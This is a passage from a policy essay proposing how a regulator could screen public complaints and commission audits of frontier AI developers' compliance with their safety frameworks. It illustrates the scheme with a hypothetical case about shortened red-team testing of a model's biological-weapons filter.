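| What exactly did the developer claim, and where? | Page 61 of Heron's system card states that the safeguards required by the framework are in place. |
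| What evidence contradicts the claim or fails to support it? | Section 4.2 does not accept a fixed list as sufficient, and the card reports no other test. |
| How can someone else check this? | Read both passages in the attached copies, which were saved on the day of the release. |
| Why does it matter? | A filter can block every known attack and still miss a new one, and this filter guards against help with biological weapons. |
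| What interest do you, your funders or any co-signatories have in the outcome? | One funder owns shares in a rival developer. It did not see the submission in advance. |

The saved copies matter because a developer can change its framework, and the auditor has to apply the version in force on the day of the release.

One objection is that competitors could use the scheme to harass each other. TikTok told Ofcom that each organisation should be limited to one super-complaint a year to prevent "vexatious and frivolous claims". The British rules already limit each organisation to one every six months. But funding from a rival does not change the content of the cited page, so a declared interest should make the screeners look harder for selective quotation but should not disqualify the submission.

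Undeclared interests are a bigger problem. A competitor could secretly fund a friendly nonprofit, for example. Some respondents to Ofcom wanted compulsory disclosure of funding and foreign links, but Ofcom said it had no power to add this requirement. In a joint complaint, the regulator has to vet only the lead organisation. Under the draft test, every signatory therefore has to answer a question about its interests, and a false answer could bar it from filing again.

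Even with a form, a funder could stay hidden. A rival could then direct most of the audits at one company, even if it paid only for accurate complaints. The audit body could reduce, but not remove, this advantage by checking whether other developers follow the same kind of rule.

A ban on all industry ties would go too far. Reset Tech, a civil society group, warned Ofcom that strict independence rules could exclude credible organisations that had once worked with platforms. The same problem arises in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Disclosure should be enough for complainants too, because anyone can check Testwatch's conclusion, while readers have to take much of an auditor's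 on trust.

### Screening 200 submissions

Suppose the audit body receives 200 submissions a year, of which 20 are well founded. Its screeners pass 80% of the sound submissions and, by mistake, 10% of the unsound ones:

submissions sent on = (20 × 0.8) + (180 × 0.1) = 16 + 18 = 34

The screeners reject 90% of unsound submissions, but more than half of the cases they pass are still unsound because unsound submissions outnumber sound ones nine to one.

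A second, independent screen of the same quality would pass about 13 of the 16 sound cases and about 2 of the 18 unsound ones. Most of the remaining 15 or so cases would be worth an audit, but the two screens together would have rejected about 7 of the original 20 sound submissions.

AI tools could make submissions much easier to write. If the total rose to 2,000 while the number of sound ones stayed at 20, the same two screens would give a very different result.

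| | 200 submissions | 2,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions | 20 | 20 |
| Sent on by the first screen | 34, of which 16 are sound (47%) | 214, of which 16 are sound (7%) |
| Sent on by the second screen | About 15, of which about 13 are sound (88%) | About 33, of which about 13 are sound (39%) |
| Sound submissions lost | About 7 | About 7 |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so 15 audits would cost $4.5 million to $9 million. The surge in submissions would raise the total to between $10 million and $20 million, with most of the money spent on unsound cases. An audit of a single clause should cost less, but the proportions would be the same.

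A third screen would cut the 33 cases to about 12, but the three screens together would have rejected roughly half of the sound submissions. Improving the first screen would be better. To send on only 34 cases out of 2,000, it would have to pass fewer than 1% of the unsound ones. Software could help catch invented quotations by checking whether each quotation appears on the cited page. It would be less reliable at judging whether the complainant had understood the passage. The six-month limit would stop one organisation from flooding the audit body, but a hundred organisations could still do so by each filing once.

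The calculation also assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If the second group of screeners read the first group's reasons and simply agreed with them, all 34 cases would go through again. The second group should therefore not see those reasons, and should include people with different expertise.

Some rejected submissions could be saved if the audit body explained each rejection and gave the complainant two weeks to correct the fault. Under the harsher British rules, an organisation that files a weak complaint generally has to wait six months from filing before it can submit another, which could be longer than the time between two model releases.

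### The developer's reply and the decision to audit

Testwatch's submission passes both screens, and the audit body sends it to Brackwater. TikTok wanted complainants to contact the company themselves before filing. The OSA Network, another civil society group, and Reset Tech told Ofcom that this could be unsafe or unrealistic in some cases, such as those involving whistleblowers. If the audit body contacts the company instead, it can withhold the name of anyone who might face retaliation.

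Brackwater replies that outside specialists did carry out the ten-day test. It says it left this out of the system card to avoid helping attackers, but it attaches no records.

If the company had enclosed the specialists' dated report, the audit body could have closed the case and asked for a correction to the card. Requiring a reply therefore costs little and can end unsound cases before anyone pays for an audit. But Brackwater responded to doubt about its first claim with a second claim that nobody outside the company can check.

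A committee with a majority of outside members then has two weeks to decide whether to approve an audit. It must publish its reasons either way, and it may refuse only on a few listed grounds, for example that the reply has settled the matter.

The committee should refuse a submission because of a court case only when the court is likely to decide the specific claim in it. UK Government rules are broader and let the regulator reject a complaint if a British court is considering any part of the matter. A rule as broad as this or South Korea's could block almost any audit of OpenAI while California's lawsuit continues.

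### What the auditor may see

The committee finds that it can settle the question only with Brackwater's records, so it orders an audit. The audit body appoints the auditors and pays them from a levy on all frontier developers, one of the payment models that Brundage and colleagues list.

Stein and colleagues think public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, while private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing governance. Testwatch's question is mostly about records, so private auditors would be enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests pairing large accounting firms with specialist evaluators such as METR, because the firms know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, and the opposite is true of the evaluators.

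Homewood and colleagues also describe how to turn a broad commitment into specific checks. Before they open any files, the auditors write down what section 4.2 requires:

- Did outside specialists do the testing?
- Did they spend ten working days on it?
- Could they change their attacks as they went along?
- Did they test the same filter that Brackwater released with Heron?

The auditors then ask for the specialists' contract and report, the test logs and the record of the decision to release the model, and interview staff in private. If Brackwater withholds something without adequate justification, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the company's best defence would be to refuse access.

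Giving outsiders this access creates a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording every file a reviewer opens and dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. The simplest precaution is to show the auditors only what they need to answer the question. In this case, that means dates, version numbers and the terms of the test, but not the prompts that defeated the filter.

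Other findings couldn't be reported without dangerous detail. If Testwatch had discovered a new way past the filter, both the screeners and the auditors would need the exact prompt. The form would need a sealed annex that only a few vetted people could open. These measures make a leak less likely, but the objection still stands for findings of this kind, because a reviewer could be careless or corrupt, and nobody can take back a published method for getting help with a biological weapon.

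### The published result and the duty to respond

The records show that outside specialists did test the filter, but for six days instead of ten. Brackwater then replaced it with a newer version that the specialists never saw. The company has a week to correct factual errors in the draft, and the final report includes the company's objections. If the company and the auditors disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator decides.

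The public version states that Brackwater did not follow section 4.2 when it released Heron, and gives the two reasons. It does not say whether the filter is safe. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between reviewing whether a company kept its rules (compliance) and reviewing whether those rules are good enough (adequacy). A company with weak rules could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. If Brackwater had promised only "appropriate testing" in section 4.2, the auditors might have had to report that they could not determine whether it had complied.

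The audit could also have cleared the company. If the specialists had spent ten days on the right filter, the auditors would have reported that, and Brackwater's only fault would have been an incomplete system card.

A more awkward objection is that the scheme penalises openness. Testwatch found the problem because Brackwater described its test accurately. If Brackwater had written in its system card only that it had tested its safeguards thoroughly, Testwatch would have had much less to work with. The law could set minimum contents for system cards and let organisations file over a missing item, as the Midas Project might have done over OpenAI's missing ratings. Even then, developers would have a reason to publish no more than the minimum.

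Brackwater has four weeks to respond in public to each finding. It could repeat the test on the current filter and correct the card, or explain why it refuses. Homewood and colleagues discuss a stronger option, in which a company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Brackwater might then have to finish the ten-day test before releasing a more capable model. The audit body would need a further legal power to impose that delay. Under a weaker law, it could only pass the report to the Attorney General, who would not have to act on it.

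### Fifteen weeks

If everyone keeps to the time limits, the public sees the result 15 weeks after Testwatch files. This is quick for such a scheme. The British regulator has up to 120 days just to assess an organisation's eligibility and respond to its complaint, and it can pause that period while it waits for information.

The process is still slow compared with the pace of AI releases. According to Capital, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If an organisation had filed on the day of the preview, the auditors would have reported between mid-September and mid-October, after both later models had come out.

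A late report can still be useful when the finding concerns a company's general practices. If Brackwater cut short the testing for Heron, it may have done the same for the next model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge, so the team could check the newer release as well. But if the finding is that a model on sale today can help someone make a weapon, 15 weeks is far too long to wait.

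Several groups asked Ofcom for a faster route for urgent harms. Ofcom replied that the regulations fixed the time limits and that organisations could send it urgent evidence outside the formal process. Evidence sent that way may get a quick response, but the sender has no right to a published answer. A fast track with powers such as temporarily halting a release would be the part of the scheme most open to abuse. A competitor would gain most by filing a few days before a rival's launch, when the screeners would have the least time to check the complaint. No existing scheme handles this problem well.
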